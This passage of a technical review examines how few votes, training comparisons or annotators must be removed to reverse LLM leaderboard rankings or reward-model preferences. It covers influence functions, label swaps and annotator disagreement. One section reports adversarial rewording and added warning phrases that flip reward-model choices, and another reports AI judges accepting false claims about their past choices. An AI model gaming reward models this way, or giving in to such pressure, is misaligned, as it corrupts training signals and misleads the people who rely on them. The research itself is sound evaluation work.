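Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a much stricter test. They picked one pair of neighbouring ranks in each dataset and looked for changes that would put the lower-ranked model's whole interval above the higher-ranked model's. This took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as reversing the scores alone. The number of deletions rose from 2 to 19 between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, and from 13 to 62 between second and third on MT-bench. In the tennis data, one deletion reversed the scores of the players in eighth and ninth place, but the search found no way to separate their intervals by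 deleting up to 5% of the matches. On Webdev Arena, the number rose from 3 to 342, which is probably far above the true minimum, since 23 flips were enough.

The strict test doesn't count swaps between models that remain tied, so the fragility it finds is harder to dismiss. But a 95% interval loses its usual meaning when an analyst has chosen which votes to keep based on their effect on the result, so those 19 deletions aren't evidence that the 23rd-placed model is better. The boundaries were also mostly far from the top, so the test doesn't show how many deletions would produce such a reversal for first place.

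### How few is too few?

Nobody has established how small a drop count must be before a conclusion counts as fragile. Huang and colleagues use 1% of the data as a reference level, which is much harder to pass on some datasets than on others. If all competitors are about equally strong and meet equally often, dropping the worst 1% of the data can overturn a lead of nearly ten standard errors on Chatbot Arena, a little over one on MT-bench, and about half of one in the tennis data. The three datasets that passed at 1%, the tennis matches and the two versions of MT-bench, are also the smallest, so their size may have helped them as much as the quality of their judgements.

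An alternative is to examine why a small deletion has such a large effect. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* attributes this to the data in two well-known economic studies. One measured how a Mexican aid programme affected household spending. For one group of non-poor households, deleting 21 of its 3,769 households reversed the estimated effect. Spending averaged 226 pesos across the group but 2,670 among the 21, one of which spent 5,801. In the other study, on whether dictatorships overstate economic growth, the influential data points came from a few countries and years, so they were not independent of each other.

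The remedy tested there is the Huber loss. Ordinary regression penalises the square of each error, which gives the largest errors the most influence. The Huber loss squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. With it, reversing the estimate for those non-poor households took 124 deletions instead of 21. The number needed rose by a factor of two to six in five of the six aid datasets, and stayed at five in the sixth, where the original effect had not been significant. Broderick and colleagues, who had studied the same programme, found that removing extreme spending values does not necessarily make the results sturdier.

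Extreme outcomes can't explain why leaderboards are fragile. A household can spend thirty times the average, but a vote can only be a win, a loss or a tie, so its outcome is never more than one win away from the prediction. Dependence between votes might explain the fragility, because one person can cast many votes.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, offer a formal test of whether a small group of data points has more influence than chance would produce. Even ordinary data have a most influential group, and its influence can be large just because the analyst searched for the maximum. To run the test, the analyst sets the suspicious group aside and divides the remaining data into blocks. The analyst then finds the most influential group in each block, fits a distribution to those maximums, and adjusts it for the blocks being smaller than the full dataset. The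 adjusted distribution gives the probability of finding by chance a group at least as influential as the suspicious one.

Even when deleting a few data points reverses a result, their influence isn't necessarily excessive. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, deleting 77 changed a coefficient from −0.041 to 0.112, a significant effect in the opposite direction, but the test classed this as normal variation. Deleting a different set of 17 only moved the coefficient to −0.022, yet the test found their influence excessive (p = 0.019). In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, a single bird hid a clear relationship between head size and leg length. The test flagged that bird, and somebody had probably entered its two measurements in the wrong columns.

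So a group with normal influence can still decide a conclusion. The test helps an analyst find errors and unusual cases, but a result that passes it may still not generalise.

Konrad and Kuschnig's method also works only for linear regression so far, and they leave other models to future work. If someone extended it to Bradley-Terry rankings, it would probably not flag the two votes that decide first place on Chatbot Arena as unusual, since each moves the score gap by only a few thousandths.

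## How few training comparisons can change which response a reward model prefers?

No published study appears to have searched for the fewest training comparisons whose removal reverses a reward model's choice between two responses, although researchers have swapped training labels at random and removed large blocks of data. Nobody seems to have tested how such a removal would affect the language model that the reward model trains, either.

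Unlike a leaderboard, which puts a few dozen models in one order, a reward model orders every pair of responses to every prompt, including responses no annotator ever saw. The number of training comparisons that must be removed to reverse the order differs from pair to pair. Some pairs will have almost equal rewards, so removing a single comparison could reverse them. A more useful result would be the share of new pairs that an analyst could reverse by removing, say, ten comparisons.

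The nearest existing methods are for classifiers. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal flips one prediction. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) looks for the fewest training labels to change to get the same result, and retrains the classifier to check whether the prediction flips. An analyst could use either approach on a reward model, most easily on one with fixed features.

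### Fixed features and one trainable layer

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a layer with a single output to a language model. Suppose they freeze the language model and train only the new layer. Each response y to a prompt x then has a fixed list of numbers φ(x, y), called its features, and its reward is their weighted sum θᵀφ(x, y). For comparison n, let z_n be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the reward difference θᵀz_n into p_n, the fitted probability of the recorded choice.

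*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. With fixed features, this training is ordinary logistic regression. The Arena fit is the special case in which the features record only which model wrote the response.

The influence formula for leaderboards therefore carries over. Take two responses a and b to the same prompt, and let d be the features of a minus those of b. The reward model prefers a if θᵀd is positive. Deleting comparison n changes that difference by about

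−dᵀ H⁻¹ z_n (1 − p_n)

Here H is the same information matrix as before, built from z_n instead of x_n. A comparison matters most if its outcome was surprising, if its two responses differed in the same way as a and b do, and if few other comparisons differed in that way. The analyst can sort these values, delete the comparisons whose removal should do most to reverse the model's preference, and refit. With thousands of features, some combination of weights may predict every choice perfectly, and then no finite weights give the best fit. Analysts avoid this by penalising large weights, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H.

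Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, whether they include a safety warning and whether they list many steps. In 100 training comparisons, the responses differ only in the warning, and annotators preferred the one with the warning in 60. In another 20, the responses differ only in the steps, and annotators preferred the longer list in 11. The fitted weights are ln(60/40) = 0.405 for the warning and ln(11/9) = 0.201 for the steps, so the model scores a short answer with a warning 0.205 higher than a long list without one.

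Deleting one of the nine comparisons that the longer list lost should raise its weight by about 0.111, so two deletions should be enough to reverse the preference. Refitting the model without those two comparisons gives a weight of ln(11/7), or 0.452, which confirms that they are enough. No single deletion is, so two is the minimum. Deleting only comparisons that the warning won would take twelve deletions.

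None of the 120 comparisons compares a warning with a list of steps, and the two deleted ones could come from prompts on any topic. Yet deleting them reverses the reward model's choice for every pair of a warning and a list of steps. The deletions change a rule that the reward model applies to all prompts, whereas on a leaderboard they might swap two entries.

Real datasets are far larger, and Anthropic's HH dataset has 160,800 training comparisons. If the influence scores roughly follow a normal distribution, deleting about 10 comparisons could reverse a reward difference of a tenth of a standard error. A difference of 1.96 standard errors, just large enough to be statistically significant, would take about 240 deletions, or 0.15% of the data. These are rough estimates for a model with fixed features. Refitting such a model takes little compute, so they would be fairly easy to check.

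### Training the whole network

In most reward models, training also adjusts the underlying language model, so the features depend on the comparisons. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with influence scores in neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian makes it invertible but changes what the formula estimates. Masking is also a risk in these models.

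The matrix is also too big to compute. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that had 42 million adjustable numbers even after they froze most of the network. Its H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Their approximation replaces the inverse matrix with products of gradients, and they compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000. The worst-case error of this kind of approximation grows with the size of the layers, and the results can't be checked against exact influence scores because those would take too much computation.

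Sindlinger and colleagues tested approximations of this kind on small GPT-2-style language models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the model learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether those sentences received the highest influence scores. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact. An analyst who deletes the top-scoring comparisons from a reward model's training set could also miss the ones that matter most.

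Refitting a leaderboard without certain votes shows whether they changed the ranking, because the same votes always give the same scores. A neural network can give different answers each time it is trained, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one response about who created Superman. This example is only weak evidence that the models prefer different responses, because they could score one response differently and still agree on which of two responses is better. But Banerjee and colleagues also report substantial disagreement between the models more generally.

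Average accuracy varies much less. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five random seeds, and its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, varied by only about 0.011, although one category varied by 0.072. A stable average can still hide many reversals, because two models that are each right on 75% of pairs could disagree on anywhere from none to half of the pairs.

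If two runs on identical data can disagree about a pair, a reversal after deleting ten comparisons and retraining once doesn't show that the deletion caused it. The analyst would have to repeat the training many times with and without the ten, and compare how often each response wins. *LoRIF* (2026), for example, trained 2,550 small GPT-2 models to measure the effects of deleting 50 training examples one at a time, with 51 models for each of 50 random seeds. Within each seed, every model started from the same initial weights and took the data in the same order, so only the deletion differed.

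That applied only to single examples chosen in advance. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out that finding the true effect of removing a set of examples generally requires fully retraining the model for each set.

### Finding bad labels with influence scores

Influence scores have proved useful on reward models for a different purpose, looking for biased labels. Min and colleagues (not the team that simulated vote rigging on Arena) took 15,000 HH comparisons and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. In a second set, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more flattering response. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each set, then used influence scores to estimate how much each comparison raised the error on a small, clean validation set.

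If someone picks one flipped and one untouched comparison at random, the flipped one has the more harmful influence score 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and most of the other scoring methods tested reached about 60%. A validation set of as few as 50 clean examples was enough, but taking those examples from a different dataset cut the figure for length to 62%.

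They then applied the method to the original HH labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons it ranked most harmful to be mislabelled, against 13 of 100 chosen at random. So influence scores can find comparisons that pull a reward model in an unwanted direction. Replacing the validation error with the reward difference between two responses would turn the same calculation into a worst-case search for that pair, but Min and colleagues did not try this.

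Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, come closer to worst-case dropping because they removed comparisons and retrained. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries. To save computing time, they didn't show the model the posts being summarized.

Removing the 10% of comparisons that seemed most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Removing the most helpful comparisons had a much larger effect. Deleting the top 30%, about 2,500 comparisons, lowered accuracy to about 56% when they were chosen by influence score, and to chance when they were chosen by a cruder method that ignores H and measures only how similar two examples' gradients are.

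The cruder method therefore found a more damaging set of comparisons than the method with better theoretical support. The two methods largely agreed about which comparisons were the worst, but their lists of the best overlapped little more than they would by chance. An analyst who relied on influence scores alone would have underestimated how fragile this reward model was. However, a 30% deletion is very large, and the experiment doesn't show how few comparisons would have to be removed to reverse any particular choice.

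### Swapping labels at random

Corrupting labels at random is a much milder test than corrupting the labels that do the most damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the comparisons. The models were based on DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion. Wu measured the reward margin, which is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over 8,552 test pairs. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

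Accuracy changed far less. For DeBERTa it stayed above 61% until more than 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Choices that differ from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If people prefer a response with probability p, and a random share s of the labels is wrong, the recorded preference becomes q, where

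q − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

As long as s is below 50%, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, random swaps would shrink every reward difference but reverse none. By this formula, a small difference halves when 25% of labels are wrong, and a difference that gives the better response a 95% chance of being preferred halves at about 15%. DeBERTa's 16% is within that range, but Gemma's 33% is above it, possibly because Wu trained for only one pass through the data, which may leave a network short of the best fit. For both models, halving the reward margin does not mean that half of the model's choices change.

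Real data are limited, so some choices do reverse. With 10% of the training comparisons swapped, the reward model changed its choice on about 970 test pairs. Roughly 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. A developer who tracks only accuracy would miss nearly all of these reversals. Some of them might have happened without any swaps, but Wu does not report how often two models trained on clean data disagree.

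Performance also declined slowly in other experiments with random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.843 on RewardBench with clean labels and 0.804 with 25% random corruption. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The accuracy of one of them, Dr.DPO, fell from 66.2% to 58.8% on HH over five rates of random label flips.

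We can infer little about the worst case from these results. Like the Chatbot Arena ranking that Huang and colleagues tested, a reward model could tolerate a lot of random damage to its data and still depend on a few dozen comparisons for a particular choice. People who tamper with training comparisons can also make a reward model fail in ways they choose.

Wu also selected labels to swap by margin. Swapping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins changed 40% of DeBERTa's choices, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%, about as many as random swaps. Wu concludes that errors on close calls do the most harm. Logistic regression with fixed features should show the opposite, because a swap changes the sum that the fit must balance by the full z_n, however close the call was, and clear-cut pairs tend to differ more in their features. Training the full network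 may explain the discrepancy, but the finding needs to be replicated before developers rely on it.

### Do annotators notice a swapped choice?

Wu's reason for swapping labels was a psychological effect called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it.

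Wu ran a version with 50 people hired online. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH and had to explain some of their choices afterward. Four times per person, the explanation page labeled the rejected response as the one they had selected. People objected in only 18 of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

One participant preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised it for "stating that it is the brightest object in the sky".

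The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate for preference labels. Participants had already chosen while looking at both responses, and an ordinary annotation project records only that choice. The swap came afterwards, with only one response on the screen. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant's explanation matched the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered their reasons even though they didn't object. In 42 cases it matched the response swapped in, and in 71 it was too vague to tell.

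The experiment does suggest that many annotators hold their preferences weakly, which makes it more plausible that they would have answered some questions differently on another day. Researchers would have to show people the same pairs twice to find out how many answers would change. Wu leaves this to future work.

Using AI judges instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu pressed the models to reconsider a choice, thirteen of them changed it at a median rate of 91%.

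### Rewording and near-duplicates

A reward model's preference can also change when the training data stay the same but the responses change slightly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started from HH test pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking without changing what the responses meant. One method repeatedly found the five words in each response that affected the reward most and had GPT-4o reword them. The other added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one.

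| Reward model | Correct choices reversed by rewording | Correct choices reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 36% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 38% | 33% |
| Beaver-7B | 53% | 76% |

These are searches for the worst case, since the rewording continued until the choice reversed or for up to 15 rounds. Ordinary rewording would reverse fewer choices. The added phrases are also a debatable test, because a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning that it was misleading. Beaver-7B was right on only 53% of the pairs before the changes, so many of its correct choices were probably luck.

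In the fixed-feature notation, rewording changes d, while deleting training comparisons changes θ. Either change can reverse the sign of θᵀd, and does so more easily when θᵀd is close to zero. The results therefore suggest that many correct choices are close calls or depend on superficial features of the text. They don't show how many training comparisons any of those choices depends on.

The mix of responses in the training data also affects the rewards a model learns. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a near-duplicate of one response can substantially change the rewards from a standard fit, even if the data reflect everyone's preferences perfectly. This happens because the fit ranks responses by their average share of wins when all pairs appear equally often, and a duplicate adds another opponent to that average.

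Suppose annotators compare each pair among three responses 100 times. B beats A by 56 to 44, A beats C by 80 to 20, and B beats C by 65 to 35. A has 124 wins and B has 121, so the fitted reward model ranks A first. Suppose we then add B′, a copy of B with one word changed. It gets the same results as B against A and C, and it splits its 100 comparisons with B evenly. A now has 168 wins and B has 171, so the model ranks B above A, although no annotator's preferences have changed. The copy's 300 comparisons are half the data and add no new opinions, but removing them puts A back in first place.

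The copy can change the rewards from an unpenalised fit only because the three results are inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever a single reward per response cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses the dataset contains.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried this with a neural network. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model gave the highest average reward to descriptions that mentioned romance. After they added near-duplicates, it gave the highest average reward to descriptions that mentioned art. When they used a modified fit that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, adding the near-duplicates left the rewards roughly the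 same.

The annotators were simulated, and Procaccia and colleagues note that real descriptions of Paris would probably not divide so neatly by topic. It is unknown how often near-duplicates distort real reward models, but language models write most of the responses that annotators compare, and these models often produce similar responses.

### From the reward model to the language model

A reversed choice matters in practice if it changes what the finished language model writes. The closest evidence comes from Wu, who trained reward models on preference data with randomly swapped labels. Instead of fully training a language model against them, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best, and scored the pick with a clean reward model (one trained without swaps). Responses picked by a clean reward model scored 0.335 higher than random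 ones. With half the labels swapped, that improvement vanished, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

With half the labels wrong, the data no longer held any information about which response people preferred, so there was no reason to expect improvement. The clean reward model is also an imperfect measure, because it was trained on labels from the same annotators and probably shares some errors with the models it evaluated.

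Full training could magnify small errors because it steers the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses it overrates by accident. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated choice between three responses, where the worst one has the least certain reward. Training on the estimated rewards alone did worse than choosing at random in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% when they gave less weight to uncertain rewards.

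## What changes when whole annotators are removed?

When an annotator leaves a project, or never joins it, the dataset loses every judgement that person would have made. The searches described so far don't account for this, because they can delete one of a person's votes and keep the rest. Yet Broderick and colleagues give missing people as one of the main reasons for testing deletions.

One person's judgements also tend to lean the same way. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two responses half the time on average, but their individual rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each of the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's HH dataset held one such choice, and its 143 annotators each made an equal share of the choices, the standard error of the overall rate would be about 0.43 points. An analyst who treated the choices as independent would calculate 0.09 points, about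 a fifth of that. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which 143 people took part, so adding more conversations with the same people would hardly reduce it.

### Counting people instead of votes

When a dataset compares only two responses or models, A and B, an analyst can find the exact minimum number of annotators who must be removed to put B ahead of A. The analyst subtracts each annotator's votes for B from their votes for A, then removes annotators in order, starting with the largest difference, until B is ahead. No smaller group would be enough, because each annotator's contribution to A's lead stays the same no matter who else is removed.

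In the earlier tally of 53 votes to 47, reversing the order took seven deletions. If one heavy contributor cast 20 of those votes, 14 for A and 6 for B, removing that person would leave A behind by 39 to 41, so the annotator drop count would be one. This reversal deletes 20 votes instead of seven, because removing a person deletes all their votes, including those for B.

Now suppose 20 people cast five votes each. Nobody's net votes can exceed five, and A leads by six, so at least two people must go. Whether two are enough depends on how one-sided each person's votes are:

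| How the 20 people voted | People to remove | Tally afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gave A all five votes, 9 gave B all five, 1 split 3–2 for A | 2 | 43 to 47 |
| 13 split 3–2 for A, 7 split 3–2 for B | 7 | 32 to 33 |

Both groups produce the same 53 to 47 split. If a file lists the votes but not who cast them, readers can't tell whether the result depends on two people or seven.

### Removing a person from a Bradley-Terry fit

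On a leaderboard, the analyst adds up the influence scores of each person's votes. If ψ_n is vote n's influence on the gap between two models, then

change from removing person a ≈ −Σ ψ_n, summed over the votes that a cast

The analyst sorts annotators by this total, removes those who do most to keep the leader ahead, and refits. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the same kind of sum to estimate the effect of removing a model and every vote involving it. They then took one Newton step on the remaining votes, because deleting that many votes also changes the information matrix H. Removing an annotator with thousands of votes would require the same correction.

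Removing an annotator can raise the score of a model they usually voted for. In the earlier example, A has beaten C in 80 of 100 games and B has beaten C in 79 of 100, which gives A a lead of 0.061. Suppose one person cast eight of the votes between B and C, five for B and three for C. Deleting B's three losses should cut A's lead by 0.143, and deleting B's five wins should add back 0.063, so removing the person should put B ahead by about 0.018. A refit without their votes puts B ahead by 0.027. B's score rises because this person voted for B less often than the other annotators did.

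Removing people is easier to test exhaustively than removing votes because there are far fewer people. MT-bench's 58 expert annotators form 1,653 pairs and 30,856 groups of three. At one second per fit, an analyst could test every group of up to three in about nine hours and prove whether removing any of them changes first place. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, ranks six models from 2,696 comparisons by seven people, so there are only 126 ways to remove between one and six people. Three of the seven, recruited from outside, cast 61.1% of the votes. *WorldJen* presents that share as a protection against bias from the four experts, but it also means that most of the data reflects three people's tastes.

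### Which datasets identify annotators

No study appears to have published an annotator drop count for a language-model ranking or a reward model. Huang and colleagues deleted votes, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted both votes and models.

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changes which model ranks first, and at most two people cast those votes. Removing everything those people submitted would probably also change the leader, because the average user cast few votes. On datasets where each person made hundreds of comparisons, the number of votes needed to change a ranking is a poor guide to the number of annotators needed.

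Removing whole annotators requires data that link each judgement to a person, and much of the public data lacks that link. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for preference datasets in which several identifiable people had judged the same items, and found two suitable ones, MT-bench and MultiPref. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons among six models, and two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the replies. Each conversation has only one participant, so an analyst can remove people but can't compare two people's views of the same reply. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, was released with combined scores and no annotator identities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, later released the individual annotations behind it. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM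 Leaderboards Are Misleading*, point out that a recent Arena release with about 89,000 decisive votes doesn't identify voters.

### How often annotators disagree with each other

Who takes part can matter because annotators often disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. These figures exclude disagreements in which no annotator had more than a slight preference. There were strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's.

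They also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. They used a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw more agreement than there had been among NVIDIA's annotators.

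Jha compared MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. The two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so the "expert view" of half the items depends on a rule for breaking ties. To avoid choosing a rule, Jha kept only the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd still gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-bench, the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

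Replacing all the crowdworkers with experts, about as drastic a change of annotators as a dataset allows, left the order of the six models unchanged on both datasets. Jha gives good reasons not to find this very reassuring. The switch moved each model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation). Two neighbouring models on MultiPref were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed place in 28% of samples.

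With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps between them shrink. Jha estimates that switching annotators would change at least one model's rank with probability 0.86 on a ten-model leaderboard and 0.9997 on a twenty-model one. The estimate assumes evenly spaced models and independent, normally distributed shifts, and six models are a small sample for checking those assumptions. It also counts any change in rank, so the top model could still stay first.

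A rough calculation suggests that the two groups favour somewhat different models. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, each win rate would shift by only about 1 point if the groups' disagreements were unrelated to which model wrote which response. The observed shifts were nearly twice that.

The choice of annotators also affects how AI judges appear to perform. Jha tested three judges, and all agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A developer could therefore raise a judge's reported rate of agreement with humans by choosing different annotators.

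### How often they disagree with themselves

Two people may disagree because they want different things, or because neither has a settled view and both would answer differently tomorrow. Telling these explanations apart requires asking the same person the same question twice, which few projects do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched existing datasets for these repeated questions. Their work follows a long line of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

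One analysis of PRISM found 683 cases where the same person had scored replies to two nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The 20% figure overstates how inconsistent people are, because only 65 of the 136 cases involved nearly identical replies, and a person can reasonably score two different replies differently. The analysis's figures also vary widely. Another of its tables, at the same similarity threshold, gives 55% of 43,933 pairs.

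The clearest evidence that people contradict themselves is 44 cases where someone gave the same reply from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated a polite greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. The researchers selected these cases for their large differences, so they don't show how often people contradict themselves.

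The PluriHarms dataset gives a better estimate of how consistent individual annotators are. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings by the same person, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

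Some of this may reflect differences in meaning between the prompts. The second reactor prompt asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds less like sabotage, and its average rating was 15 points lower. On a pair of prompts about Goldman Sachs, only 5% of ratings were more than 30 points apart.

Both datasets record scores, which can shift without changing a preference. Someone in a generous mood might score every response 20 points higher and still rank them in the same order. So we can't tell from these rates how often a person would reverse a choice between two responses, although Wu's finding that few people notice a swapped choice suggests reversals could be fairly common.

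### Mistakes, unclear prompts and different tastes

The effect of removing a dissenting annotator depends on why they dissented. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators disagreed, and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
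| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors account for a minority of the disagreements between annotators. One annotator may have missed a false claim, or noticed it and thought it unimportant. Annotators are also sometimes inattentive. In PRISM, one model only repeated a user's question, and the same person scored this failure 1 one time and 47 another. Removing a careless annotator should make the remaining data more accurate.

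Unclear prompts cause a different kind of disagreement between annotators. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what the server does, while the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Removing the annotator who preferred the description wouldn't settle what the user wanted, and a replacement might well make the same choice.

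Instructions to annotators can be just as unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Someone who always applies the same unusual meaning would pass any test of self-consistency. OpenAI's early instructions asked contractors to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne expects this wording to leave an annotator unsure whether to apply company policy, their own values or the public's, and suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain low agreement in the field.

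The remaining causes of disagreement are mostly matters of taste, and a few involve values. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a response should explain how to physically discipline a pet or reject the idea. On these questions, removing an annotator changes whose taste or values the data represent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than error. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they inferred the causes from reading the responses, and each annotator judged each pair only once. A split over length could come from one person who always prefers short answers and another who always prefers long ones, or equally from two people who don't care much about length. If the researchers had shown the same people the pairs again, a split that persisted would have suggested a real difference between them.

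Similar model quality doesn't explain the disagreement between the crowd and the experts either. When Jha sorted MultiPref's comparisons by the gap in overall quality between the two models, the crowd's majority label differed from the experts' on 48% of items for the most closely matched models and 51% for the least closely matched.

Developers often combine several annotators' labels into one majority label before training a reward model, which hides disagreement. Removing an annotator can then change labels without deleting any comparisons. If two annotators prefer A and one prefers B, removing one of the two turns A's win into a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on MultiPref's majority labels. On pairs where annotators agreed, the model gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figure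 was still 66%. Training on every annotator's label instead lowered these figures to 67% and 58%.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report the closest thing to an experiment that drops annotators. They conclude that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms.

They began by having three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five ratings, they then calculated

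inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators, those with ratios below the median, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65.

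The study imitated a small annotation project by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

It isn't clear how these counts lead to 18.6%. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the two counts together, 28, are 18.6% of about 150. If the figure comes from the second calculation, keeping only the consistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts. The paper also reports that filtering shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by about 6.6 points.

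A larger problem is that careful rating can raise the ratio. The prompts within a theme range from mild to extreme, so a careful person should rate them differently. One PluriHarms prompt asks which household items people misuse for self-injury so that the user can avoid the risks. Someone who rates that prompt low and a graphic self-harm prompt high has a large variance within the theme, while someone who rates anything about self-harm near 100 has almost none. The finding that consistent annotators are stricter may therefore partly reflect low ratios among people who object to whole topics. Filtering by this ratio could remove people who make finer distinctions.

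Using only a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts, because results from fewer people vary more by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 17 changes are due to inconsistency. They say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

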